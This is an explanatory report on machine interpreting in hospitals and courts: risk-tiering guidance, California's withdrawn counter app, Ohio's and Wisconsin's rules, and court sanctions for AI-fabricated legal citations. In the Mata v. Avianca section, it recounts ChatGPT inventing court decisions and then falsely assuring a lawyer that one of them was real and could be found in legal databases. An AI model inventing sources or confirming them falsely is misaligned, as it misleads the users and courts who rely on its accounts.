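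A pass mark set for human interpreters could still serve as a minimum. A hospital would then need to add tests for the machine's weak points, including numbers, drug names, dialects and pronouns. It would also need to keep separate counts of the errors that nobody caught and those that speakers could repair, and to repeat the tests after each major update.

### Choosing which conversations a machine may handle

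The interpreting profession has no agreed pass mark for machines, so it has concentrated on restricting where they work. In June 2024 the SAFE AI Task Force, an industry group founded in 2023, published guidance on AI interpreting. *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board* (Shaul, 2024) lists the guidance's four principles: users' autonomy, their safety and wellbeing, public transparency about the quality of the AI, and companies' accountability for errors and harm.

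A set of slides, the SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024), turns this into a procedure. Staff first ask whether the encounter is low risk, and call a human interpreter if it isn't. If it is, they can use AI for simple content. For complex content, they can use AI only if it can handle the material and a human oversees it. Because staff assess risk first, high-risk conversations go to a human interpreter however capable the AI is. The federal rule on written translations works in the same way.

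The weakness of this procedure is that staff must judge the risk before anyone has spoken. Shaul speaks for the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET), which grew out of the task force's advisory group on sign language and works to put Deaf perspectives at the centre of AI design. He argues that low and high risk are not two ends of a single scale, because an innocuous exchange can have serious consequences. Ordering lunch is routine, for example, but it becomes dangerous if the interpreter leaves out the customer's peanut allergy.

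CoSET and the task force therefore assess risk along three dimensions: whether the technology works as intended, the needs of the person who depends on it, and the setting. Shaul explains these in Localization Today's *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* (2026), a podcast interview. A problem with any of them can call for a safeguard, ranging from asking for consent to not using AI at all. Molly Glass, also of CoSET, summarizes what could be harmed as "Life, Liberty and livelihood". The dimensions matter for Deaf patients because products often assume that everyone can hear a voice, and because signs vary by region. Shaul notes that the sign used in Maine for Portland means "purple" elsewhere.

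The framework is part of a toolkit, of which Part A came out in August 2025. It has five checklists, covering an organisation's readiness, its setting, the risks, the vendor and the wording of a tender. Staff rate each use on a five-point scale from "no risk" to "high risk". Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, a trade-press review, points out that the toolkit never defines low or high risk and leaves each organisation to decide. This avoids claiming more than the evidence supports, but two hospitals could fill in the same form for the same conversation and reach opposite answers. Parts B and C, on technical specifications and the law, had not been published when the interview appeared in March 2026.

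### Consent, handover and responsibility

NCIHC based its own questions for hospitals on the 2024 guidance. It wants patients and clinicians to be able to refuse AI every time and have a qualified human interpret instead. The Australian professional body AUSIT's *Position Statement on AI in Translation Interpreting* (2025) likewise obliges providers to disclose AI use so that users can choose a person. Patients seem to agree, since 89% of 250 people who use interpreters told the task force's survey that they wanted to know whether a person or a machine was interpreting.

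When a hospital asks a patient to consent to machine interpreting, the machine may have to interpret the question. The hospital can avoid this by preparing the explanation in advance and having a translator check it. The patient also needs a real choice, and has little choice if the alternative at midnight is a two-hour wait.

Someone has to notice when a machine-interpreted conversation needs a human interpreter. In *Beyond translation*, Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinicians ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, and switch to an interpreter whenever understanding is in doubt. Asking patients to repeat instructions is a good habit but an imperfect check, because the same machine translates their replies.

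The principle that companies should be responsible for errors is the hardest to put into practice. NCIHC says human interpreters and their employers are responsible for the quality of their work, and tells hospitals to ask the vendor who is liable when the AI is wrong. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital that wants the company to pay for errors needs to put that in the contract. Otherwise, much of the risk may stay with the clinician. Brandenberger and colleagues advise doctors to use a tool only if a reasonable physician with similar resources would consider it accurate enough for the purpose.

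### Who wrote the guidance

The task force's eleven founders include the chief executive of MasterWord, an interpreting company, and one of her directors. Others came from the certification commission, NCIHC, and Boostlingo, which connects customers to human interpreters and, according to CHCF, also sells AI interpreting. Another founder was an analyst at CSA Research, the firm the task force chose to run its survey. None of the eleven was listed as representing a hospital or patients. CoSET's speakers also have commercial ties. Shaul is chief technology officer of a company that collects sign-language data for AI, and Glass works for one that builds signing avatars.

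Not all of these interests align. Interpreters lose work if machines take over, while companies that sell both human and machine interpreting gain from rules that let them sell machine interpreting for easy calls and human interpreting for the rest. The task force said at its launch that it would put users' needs ahead of commercial and employment concerns, but its use of its own survey gives some reason to doubt this. In a May 2024 presentation, the SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) reported that 44% of respondents thought a machine interpreter better than none, including 8% who strongly agreed. By October, *Interpreting with Integrity* stated that "only 8% agree". The 44% is more striking because two-thirds of the respondents were interpreters.

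### Hospitals trying it in 2026

St James's Hospital in Dublin booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, mostly in person and for less than an hour. In the summer of 2026 it asked technology companies for quotations for a translation product. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, reports that staff would use it when they urgently need to communicate, and in short appointments for quick questions about medical history. The hospital listed ease of use, medical translation quality and data protection as essential. Even quick questions can be risky, because a medical history usually includes drug allergies, and interpreters in the 2003 study made mistakes about those.

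If AI translation works in an emergency department, it may also cope with noise and hurry elsewhere. That wouldn't show that it can handle a psychiatric assessment or a conversation about dying, for which Kokorelias and colleagues would require a human interpreter. Emerson (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in the Irish Times column *Lost in translation* that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

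Monash Health in Melbourne is testing a live translation tool that it is developing with the company Heidi. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a trial in ten languages, in a network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. In England, the translation system at Stockport's NHS trust was shortlisted for two patient experience awards, according to *Improved translation services at Stockport NHS shortlisted for national patient experience awards* (Granger, 2026). Neither account gives an error rate, and an award shortlisting doesn't show how often a system makes errors.

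American companies are further along commercially. Equiti, which supplies human interpreters by video, bought the AI interpreting company Lexi in October. Pennic (2026) explains in *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models* that AI will take lower-risk, hospital-approved conversations, such as routine checks of vital signs. If something serious comes up, the clinician can switch to a human interpreter without ending the call. This is close to what the task force recommended, although it still relies on the clinician to recognise when to switch.

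CHCF found other companies going beyond low-risk conversations. Opalite's customers already use its product for clinical discussions, and No Barrier lists more than 150 sites in 12 states. But CHCF concludes that neither federal nor California rules recognise AI as a substitute for a qualified medical interpreter. Opalite addresses this by flagging riskier content for a person to review and letting staff watch and correct the translation as it happens. It cites a study with Johns Hopkins in which its translations were better than those of certified interpreters, but CHCF drew its company profiles partly from the companies' own materials. Some providers have decided to wait before using AI for interpreting. Asian Health Services in Oakland, for example, uses AI to draft written translations but uses only human interpreters.

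Independent evidence is still limited. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, a December 2025 review, found no AI application that replicated an in-person interpreter. Products have improved since the studies it covers, so the finding reflects a lack of published trials as much as limits in what the products can do.

### When the alternative is a relative

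Often no qualified interpreter would be in the room anyway, although all this caution assumes one would. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* cites figures from before the certification standards of the mid-1990s showing that professionals interpreted in 15% of encounters, relatives and other untrained people in 39%, and nobody in 46%. The use of untrained interpreters has fallen since then, but professional interpreters are still often absent. A more recent study of a Swiss children's emergency department found professional interpreting for only 15% of patients who didn't speak a local language, even though telephone interpreters were available around the clock.

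*Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, based on interviews with 20 caregivers and 22 clinicians, found that people used Google Translate mainly to fill gaps in interpreting services, for example when no interpreter was immediately available in an emergency or the telephone line was poor. A ban on AI would not protect anyone if it made these clinicians go back to relying on gestures and patients' bilingual relatives.

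*The chain of responsibility*, an article from a division of the American Translators Association, rejects the idea that any interpreting is better than none. It argues that if AI interpreting leaves a patient unable to use a service properly, the patient has had no language access. That is true when the machine fails, but it doesn't show that machines usually fail. A stronger objection is that bad interpreting can be worse than none, because a doctor who hears a fluent wrong answer will move on, when she would otherwise have known she hadn't understood and kept trying.

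The access argument is also weakest for rare languages, where interpreters are scarcest. Contra Costa Health, a Californian county system, told CHCF that emergency and maternity patients sometimes speak languages that neither its 11 interpreters nor its telephone service can cover. It named Khmu and Mayan among the rare languages it must support. Software has been trained on little text in such languages. Lexi offers about 35 languages, while Equiti's human interpreters cover more than 250. Machines are likely to help most with common languages, when the clinician is too rushed to call an available interpreter or nobody wants to pay for telephone interpreting, which CHCF says costs 2 to 5 dollars a minute.

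Brandenberger and colleagues suggest a compromise for those cases. A doctor on a night shift could use the app for a first assessment, so that treatment can begin, and then review the assessment with a live interpreter before the child goes home. The interpreter can repeat the questions about allergies, doses and times, as long as the notes record which answers came through the app.

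## Court translations: forms, counters and hearings

A court can postpone a hearing until an interpreter arrives, while a doctor treating a sick child often has to start at once. Courts therefore have less excuse for letting a machine interpret a trial. But people also deal with courts outside the courtroom, when they ask a clerk how to contest a fine, fill in a request for a restraining order or read a notice of their hearing date.

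In *Machine Translation*, Spulak (2025) advises American state courts on forms, counters and hearings. The guide comes from the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit organisation that does research and training for these courts. Spulak says they should use only qualified court interpreters in the courtroom, and never machine translation. Elsewhere, they should use interpreters or bilingual staff whenever they can, and keep machine translation for brief, simple exchanges, such as telling someone where the bathroom is, referring them to a legal aid office, or finding out roughly what they need. Software may also write the first draft of a form, a set of instructions or a transcript, provided that a professional legal translator then reviews it.

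It can be hard to tell which exchanges are simple. "Where is the bathroom?" and "Where do I file this?" look similar, but a wrong answer to the second can make someone lose their case. A conversation can also start with directions and turn into legal advice, so Spulak wants courts to train staff to notice when this happens and stop using the software.

The guide adds three safeguards. Courts should tell people when a machine has translated something, in a notice written by a human translator, and remind them that they can ask for a person instead. Before using the software face to face, staff should get the user's informed consent, including consent to how the data will be handled. Courts should also have a complaints procedure, with a record of the software's input and output. Whether someone complains should not affect their right to sue or appeal. Spulak warns courts that careless use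 could expose them to liability, but leaves each court to decide what redress to offer.

A complaints procedure only helps people who know that something went wrong. Staff from the center watched one court's translation pilot repeatedly translate "court" as a place to play sports. This confused the users, and the clerks couldn't see why because they didn't speak the language. A wrong but believable date would not have confused anyone, so users would have had no reason to complain.

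### Whether 6% is too many errors

Spulak argues that even a 6% error rate is dangerous in court. The figure comes from the study of hospital discharge phrases in which Google Translate was 94% accurate in Spanish. A person who receives a mistranslated hearing date may miss the hearing and then face arrest or lose by default, and mistranslated settlement terms may lead them to break the agreement without knowing it.

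Spulak understates the argument in one respect. The 6% error rate is per phrase, and a notice contains many phrases. If errors fall independently, a notice of ten phrases has a 46% chance of containing at least one. However, the study tested medical phrases on a version of Google Translate that is now at least five years old, so it is weak evidence about how current software handles a summons.

The bigger problem is that the same argument would rule out an error rate of 0.6%, or even 0.06%, since the hearing date could still be among the errors. It would also rule out human translators. Spulak doesn't say what error rate would be acceptable or give the rate for the translators courts now employ. One of the guide's sources compares human and AI translations of legal documents into Arabic, but Spulak mentions only the AI's faults, which include imprecise legal terms and muddled long sentences.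 In Seattle, about a third of the professional translations of hospital instructions contained an error that could affect care. Court translators may make fewer errors, but finding out would require measuring their error rate.

The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Amendments to the Rules of Superintendence for the Courts of Ohio* (2025), a draft of new rules, requires interpreters to score 80% on a written exam and 70% on each section of an oral exam for full certification. Ohio evidently doesn't expect human interpreters to be perfect, but these scores don't measure how often they make mistakes in a hearing. An exam may concentrate on hard passages, and an interpreter in court can ask a witness to repeat something.

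The formula for when a check is worth its cost gives an acceptable error rate. Suppose that a harmful error in a notice costs the recipient 5,000 dollars, that a reviewer catches 70% of such errors, and that a review costs 50 dollars. Review is then worth its cost if more than about 1.4% of notices contain a harmful error. If one review covers a form that the court prints for 500 people, as with the hospital templates, the break-even rate falls to about one in 35,000. So Spulak is right to want human review of forms even if the software becomes extremely good, but the reason is that reviewing a form costs little per reader.

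A court doesn't need a translator for each hearing date. It can have the fixed text of the notice translated once, insert the date, and use a simple program to check that the numbers match. The terms of a settlement are much harder to check this way.

### Orange County's reviewed drafts

The Superior Court in Orange County, California, follows the guide's model for documents. Its Court Application for Translation is a customised version of Microsoft's Azure translator, the same product Seattle Children's Hospital tested. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the court started with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages its users needed most. It hired certified translators and interpreters to check quality, and it tracks errors to improve the system. It puts a disclaimer on translated documents.

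The center lists cost savings and faster turnaround among the benefits, but gives no figures for cost, volume or accuracy. The most useful figure would be how much the translators correct. If they rewrite half of each draft, the software may save little. If they change almost nothing, another court would want to know whether the drafts are good or the translators have stopped checking them, which the court could probably find out from its own error records.

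A shortage of interpreters helps explain why courts want machine translation. The Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2025) reports 1,856 certified and registered court interpreters in the state for 6.4 million residents with limited English. That is one interpreter for about every 3,400 of these residents, and 32% of the interpreters are over 65.

### An unreviewed app at the counter

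Orange County also took part in an experiment with voice-to-text interpreting. According to the Judicial Council of California, the state's chief justice asked in 2017 for a study of its use at filing counters and self-help centers, which help people who have no lawyer. The resulting app, CA Courts Translator, transcribed what a clerk or visitor said and translated the transcript. At least 32 county courts used it at various times between about 2020 and 2026.

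In December 2023, legal aid groups began requesting records of these conversations from the Judicial Council and 13 county courts. They then had qualified translators produce their own versions for comparison. In August 2026, 35 organisations published examples in a letter to the council, *Language Access in California Courts* (California Rural Legal Assistance, 2026).

| What the speaker meant | What the app produced |
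|---|---|
| A Spanish speaker has a DUI (a charge of driving under the influence) | The speaker has an IUD (a contraceptive device) |
| A clerk gives a deadline, apparently January 17 | A deadline of 1:17 "on this date", in Spanish |
| A clerk explains a plea of "no contest" | "There is no competition", in Spanish |
| A Punjabi speaker does not have much money | "I have so much money" |
| A clerk asks an Arabic speaker for the name, phone number and address of the person a restraining order is against | A request for the name of the person "who receives the phone number" |

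The app often translated faithfully after mishearing. It transcribed "DUI" as "DIU", the Spanish abbreviation for an IUD, and translated that correctly. The clerk then told the visitor that the court had no new case for them. Another visitor typed "diguay", which is how "DUI" sounds to a Spanish speaker, and the app left the word unchanged. The visitor tried to explain that they couldn't get a driver's license for another three months. The clerk missed this and offered them more time to bring one in.

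Some of the output was too absurd to mislead anyone for long. A clerk was explaining to a visitor with a 700-dollar traffic fine how to ask for a lower one. The clerk seems to have said something like "asking the judge to reduce a fee", which the app turned into "Sting the judge to reduce a fever". The Punjabi mistake is more dangerous, because a clerk who reads that a visitor has plenty of money has no reason to mention a fee waiver.

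These examples show what kinds of error the app made, but not how often it made them. The advocates were making a case against the app, so they picked striking failures, and they don't report how many conversations they read. They also had to infer most of the consequences, since the records end when the visitor leaves the counter.

The courts' own evidence was no better. The records include a survey in which 14 of 18 staff responses rated the app's accuracy at 7 or higher. Two gave it a 10, the highest score given, but one of those came from a Kings County clerk's office that had not yet used the app. The lowest score, a 1, came from Placer County, where the tablets weren't in use either. Orange County's self-help staff gave it a 9 and a 3. Clerks who don't speak a language can't judge a translation into it, so the scores probably reflect whether conversations seemed to go smoothly.

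Staff also reported using the app for much more than directions, including evictions, guardianship and family law. San Benito County listed the courtroom, "for emergency use only". The National Center for State Courts, which reviewed the app for the Judicial Council, told the council in June 2025 that the app was meant as a last resort for short, simple exchanges. It found that some of the Spanish conversations had been reviewed, but none in any other language. The center also prepared six training modules for staff about five years after the app's launch.

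The lack of checking is hard to excuse because the app kept transcripts. The two DUI conversations and the others in the table would have been in the files, and at least one dates from 2021. If a translator had read a random sample every month, the Judicial Council could have had an error rate for each language within months of the launch and used those rates to decide where to keep the app.

The service ended on April 24, 2026. The notice that replaced its website, California Courts' *CA Courts Translator*, confirms that the app is permanently disabled but gives no reason. It predates the advocates' letter by almost four months, and the Judicial Council does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026) calls for the courts to suspend automated translation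 and not sign contracts with new vendors until they have investigated what happened.

Their letter also asks that no machine translation reach a court user without review by a qualified person. This is practical for a form, but at a counter it amounts to a ban, because a reviewer who must approve every sentence might as well interpret. Whether a ban would help depends on what replaces the app. Ten of the 18 survey responses mentioned a telephone interpreting line, which would usually be a better choice. But the letter describes a self-help office in Yuba County that gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English packet for a restraining order and told her to use Google Translate. San Benito County's website tells people to bring their own interpreter. If courts turn off the software and do nothing else, more people will have to find their own way to translate.

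### Federal policy after July 2025

For years the Justice Department gave courts roughly the same advice as Spulak. In 2011 guidance that Spulak quotes, its civil rights division strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added". In 2021, a federal committee repeated that a human translator should proofread anything vital.

In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It also rescinded Executive Order 13166, President Clinton's 2000 order requiring federal agencies to write language-access guidance for the organisations they fund. In a memo of July 14, 2025 on carrying out the new order, the attorney general encouraged machine translation as a way to save money. In its announcement, *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order*, the Department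 of Justice describes the aim as minimising "non-essential multilingual services" across federal agencies.

The memo directs those agencies but doesn't bind state courts, and it can't release the courts from their duties under Title VI or the constitutional right to due process. California's courts also have a separate duty under state law to give people with limited English full and equal access. State courts have lost a clear federal explanation of how to meet such duties. In *Limited English Proficiency*, a notice dated July 17, 2025, the Department of Justice suspended lep.gov, which held much of the older guidance, and promised to replace the material when it issued new guidance. The notice was still up in March 2026, and the department had not replaced the material.

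Other parts of the federal government still call for human review of machine translation. California Rural Legal Assistance cites a General Services Administration purchasing guide, updated in December 2025, that advises against using machine translation without qualified human review. It also cites a bipartisan May 2026 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights that calls for human reviewers whenever an agency uses machine translation. Court managers can therefore find federal support for either approach.

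### Ohio's ban and Wisconsin's failed bill

States have started to write their own rules. Ohio's Rule 87, which took effect on November 13, 2025, prohibits courts from using AI to interpret legal proceedings or translate substantive legal documents, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations* (2025) reports that the ban covers forms, orders, probation conditions and closed captions. Courts may still use AI for text such as signs if they disclose it and, when possible, have a person review the translation.

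The ban on documents goes further than Spulak's advice. The draft rule that Ohio published for comment has no exception for machine translations that a translator corrects, so an Ohio court that used Orange County's method for its forms would probably break the rule. The ban gives up a possible saving without an obvious gain in safety, at least if the translator corrects the text properly. For counters, the draft rule lists only people as providers of language help, which would exclude an app like California's.

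Ohio also needed more interpreters, so the same draft amendments change the standards for human interpreters. They create a "conditionally approved" grade for candidates who score at least 55% on each section of the oral exam. If no interpreter with a credential is available, a judge can appoint someone who satisfies the court that they know the language and are prepared, but must put the reasons on the record. Ohio therefore prefers a less qualified person to a machine when good interpreters are scarce. That may be the right choice, since a person can notice confusion and ask a question, but the draft cites no comparison between the two.

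Wisconsin considered the opposite rule. The Wisconsin Legislature's *SB295* would have let a judge allow AI "in lieu of or in addition to an interpreter" in any civil proceeding. That clause sets no accuracy standard and doesn't require a human to monitor the result. Another clause would have let municipal courts and agencies allow AI too. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that state representative Dave Maxey, who backed the bill, argued that AI would make the courts faster and greatly reduce the cost of hiring interpreters. Supporters of another Wisconsin bill, which would have let state agencies use AI in place of interpreters, made a stronger argument about access, saying that local courts sometimes had to fly interpreters in from other states, according to Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting*.

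Critics replied that interpreting errors could send people to jail unfairly (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights*, 2026). People can also lose their homes or their children because of errors in civil cases. The first bill failed on March 23, 2026 (Wisconsin Legislature, *Senate Bill 295*, 2025).

Ohio's draft commentary says Rule 87 may change as the technology advances. Better software would address the concern about errors, but the commentary also cites an Ohio statute that requires the court to appoint a qualified interpreter and put that interpreter under oath. A program can't swear an oath or answer for breaking one, so the legislature would probably have to change the statute before an Ohio court could let a machine interpret a trial, however accurate it was.

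## Court filings: the lawyer's duty to check every citation

A lawyer who signs a written argument is responsible to the court for it, just as an interpreter under oath is responsible for the interpretation. Judges don't have time to research every point of law from scratch, so they rely on lawyers to cite earlier decisions that exist and that support the argument. A language model can produce fabricated citations, which refer to decisions or quotations that don't exist but are formatted like real ones. Courts have responded by insisting that lawyers check every citation, however good the software is.

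### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". The judge, Castel (2023), describes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* how Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue the point, then asked for case law, then for more cases. It described decisions that did not exist.

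Schwartz had no licence to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had checked it for style and grammar but had read none of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. The court then searched for the cases itself, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On April 25 he filed excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. A careful reading would have exposed them. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a lawsuit over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about missing a flight. Another case cites itself as a precedent. After the court threatened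 sanctions, Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the chatbot was the source.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that the case existed and that he could find it in the main legal databases. He gave two accounts of when he asked. In May he implied that the answer had misled him before he filed. In June he said he had asked only after the threat of sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

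On either account, the question was useless as a check, because the answer came from the same source as the error. Schwartz had also made a useful check by looking for *Varghese* elsewhere, but he told nobody that he had failed to find it.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to send his ruling to Mata and to each judge the chatbot had named as the author of a fake opinion.

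### What the signature certifies

Castel could rely on an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rather than a new one about AI. Under Rule 11, anyone who presents a document to a federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The duty continues for as long as they rely on the document, and a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

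A lawyer can be wrong about the law without violating Rule 11. In the New York federal courts, a judge who raises a violation on his own initiative must also find bad faith. Judge Castel found it because LoDuca signed without making any inquiry and Schwartz didn't disclose that he couldn't find one of the cases. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted in March what they had done. *Mata* is therefore weaker authority for a duty to read every case than its fame suggests.

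Appeals courts have since stated that duty more plainly. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that Rule 11 requires lawyers at least to read the decisions they rely on, and so confirm they exist. A California appeals court went further in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). There, 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified, whatever its source.

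A lawyer in the Nebraska case *State v. Smith* cited two fictitious cases but denied using generative AI to write that part of her brief, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The state's Supreme Court did not determine where the cases came from, but in December 2026 it removed them and the arguments that relied on them. It also referred her to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

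### When a tested tool needs less checking

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, took a more flexible approach in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its first ethics opinion on generative AI. The opinion, which does not bind courts, starts from a lawyer's duty to be competent and concludes that the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. If she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read every contract in the full set. The opinion also allows less checking of a tool designed for legal work, particularly if the lawyer's own experience gives her good reason to trust it.

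This is close to sampled checking, like a hospital translator reading one discharge sheet in fifty. US courts already accept a form of sampled checking when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. But Opinion 512 sets neither a sample size nor an acceptable error rate. If the lawyer tested 20 summaries and found no mistakes, the tool's error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. She would also learn little about the tool's accuracy on a different kind of contract.

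The American Bar Association does not extend this latitude to court filings. Before submitting AI output to a court, the lawyer must review it, including the citations, and correct any errors. The association's opinion and the courts therefore agree on citations. The rule for contract summaries can be different because different people rely on them. A client can accept a few errors in 500 contract summaries in return for a smaller bill, but the judge and the opposing party have not agreed to accept errors in a filing.

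### Ayinde and the duties of law firm leaders

England's High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. The head of its King's Bench Division gave the court's judgment in *Ayinde v Haringey* (Sharp, 2025).

Frederick Ayinde wanted a London council to house him temporarily while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to provide accommodation, when the law only allowed it. When the council's solicitor reported that he couldn't find the cases, Ayinde's legal team sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

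The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In Sharp's view, either the barrister had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. They put 45 citations before the court, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted or had nothing to do with the dispute. One of the fake decisions carried the name of the judge reading the papers. Sharp accepted that the solicitor hadn't known the cases were fake, partly because a deliberate deception of that kind could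 never have worked.

The judgment sets out what a court can do in such cases:

| Response | When a court may use it |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Rarely enough on its own |
| Order to pay wasted costs | The lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused unnecessary expense |
| Striking out the case | The fake citations abuse the court's process, as when a former solicitor cited 25 of them in an appeal in 2025 |
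| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites fake cases |
| Contempt of court, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately tried to interfere with justice, a crime with a maximum sentence of life |

Carelessness alone is not contempt, but the court found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against Ayinde's barrister. It decided not to because she was very junior, her regulator was already investigating, and proceedings against her alone could not deal with possible failings by the people who trained and supervised her. Sharp warned that this decision was not a precedent. The court referred the barrister and both solicitors to their regulators.

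Lawyers' professional bodies had been warning about fabricated citations since 2023, and Sharp concluded that guidance alone was not working. She therefore required heads of chambers (barristers' shared offices) and managing partners of law firms to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone who provides legal services under them understands and follows the rules. In future cases, the court will ask whether they have done so.

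This duty addresses a real weakness, because several people handled the documents in each of these cases and each could assume that somebody else had looked up the cited cases. The law centre did not normally check its barristers' citations. Ayinde's barrister said that nobody checked her written work, although her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. A second lawyer saw Al-Haroun's papers and advised against the application, but apparently didn't mention that the cited cases were fake. LoDuca had similarly trusted Schwartz.

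Sharp did not specify what measures would be enough, so a firm could circulate a memo and carry on as before. The law centre set a better example in its own response by telling its staff to check every citation they receive from any barrister. This gives a named person a task, and someone else can confirm that it was done.

### England decides against a declaration

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, spent much of 2026 considering whether lawyers needed new rules. Its working group published an interim report on February 17, according to the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Most respondents thought lawyers' existing duties were sufficient, the law firm Weightmans reports in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*. Weightmans called this welcome news for insurers and the law firms they use,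 many of which already draft with AI.

The final report, published in October, has 15 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* explains that lawyers would not have to declare their use of AI in written arguments or name the tools they used. They would remain responsible for accuracy under their existing duties. Witnesses and experts would face new declarations, because AI could change the substance of their evidence. The working group also wants guidance for people who represent themselves to be considered urgently. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules must decide whether to adopt these proposals.

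A declaration of AI use would have helped a busy judge decide which briefs to examine first, but it wouldn't have shown whether the cases were real. Ayinde's barrister, who denied using AI, would presumably have declared that she hadn't. And once most lawyers use AI, nearly all of them would make the declaration, so it would no longer help the judge choose which briefs to examine first.

### Why courts still require a full check

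Looking up a citation takes little effort. The reader types the reference into a database and either finds the case or doesn't. In England, the National Archives publishes judgments online for free. The answer is also certain, whereas two competent translators can disagree about whether a phrase is wrong. One litigant who had cited fake cases asked a British tax tribunal how it could know that the tax authority's cases were any more genuine than hers. The tribunal pointed out that it had full copies of the authority's cases and that anyone could find them online.

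Checking a citation is worth the cost when the expected loss from skipping the check is larger. Suppose that a lawyer's time costs 300 dollars an hour and that a fabricated citation costs her 5,000 dollars, about the size of the fine in *Mata*. If confirming that a case exists takes one minute, the check costs 5 dollars and is worth making when more than one citation in 1,000 is fabricated. A disciplinary investigation or a lost client could make her losses much larger, which would lower the break-even rate.

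Checking only a sample of the citations would not help a lawyer much. If 1% of citations are fabricated, independently of each other, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one fabrication. If she checks half of them at random and corrects what she finds, the chance is still almost 10%. A few errors can be tolerable in a contract review, but a single fake case in a brief can get her sanctioned.

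However, the courts want lawyers to go beyond a one-minute check and read the cases, which is the only way to find out whether a real decision supports the argument. If reading takes 15 minutes, it costs 75 dollars per case. On the same figures, fabrications alone would justify that cost only if they made up more than 1.5% of citations. The better reason to read the cases is that many errors aren't fabrications. In one tax appeal that Sharp discusses, the litigant's AI-assisted argument cited several genuine cases, none of which helped him.

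Automatic lookups could make it even easier to check that a cited case exists, provided the software searches a real database of judgments instead of asking a language model. Lawyers would still need to do some reading, because a lookup doesn't show whether the case is relevant.

The remaining reason for full checking is that other people have to do the work when the lawyer doesn't. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases Mata's lawyers had cited, then the court searched, and then the clerk of another court confirmed that *Varghese* was not one of its decisions. It takes less work overall for the person who signs the document to check it once. If a signature meant only "probably accurate", every opponent and judge would have to check the citations again.

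### How often research tools are wrong

The first well-known measurements of specialist products came from Stanford, in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers. The tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions, including answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. At that time, a lawyer who followed Opinion 512's suggestion to check less when a tool was made for lawyers would have been taking a serious risk.

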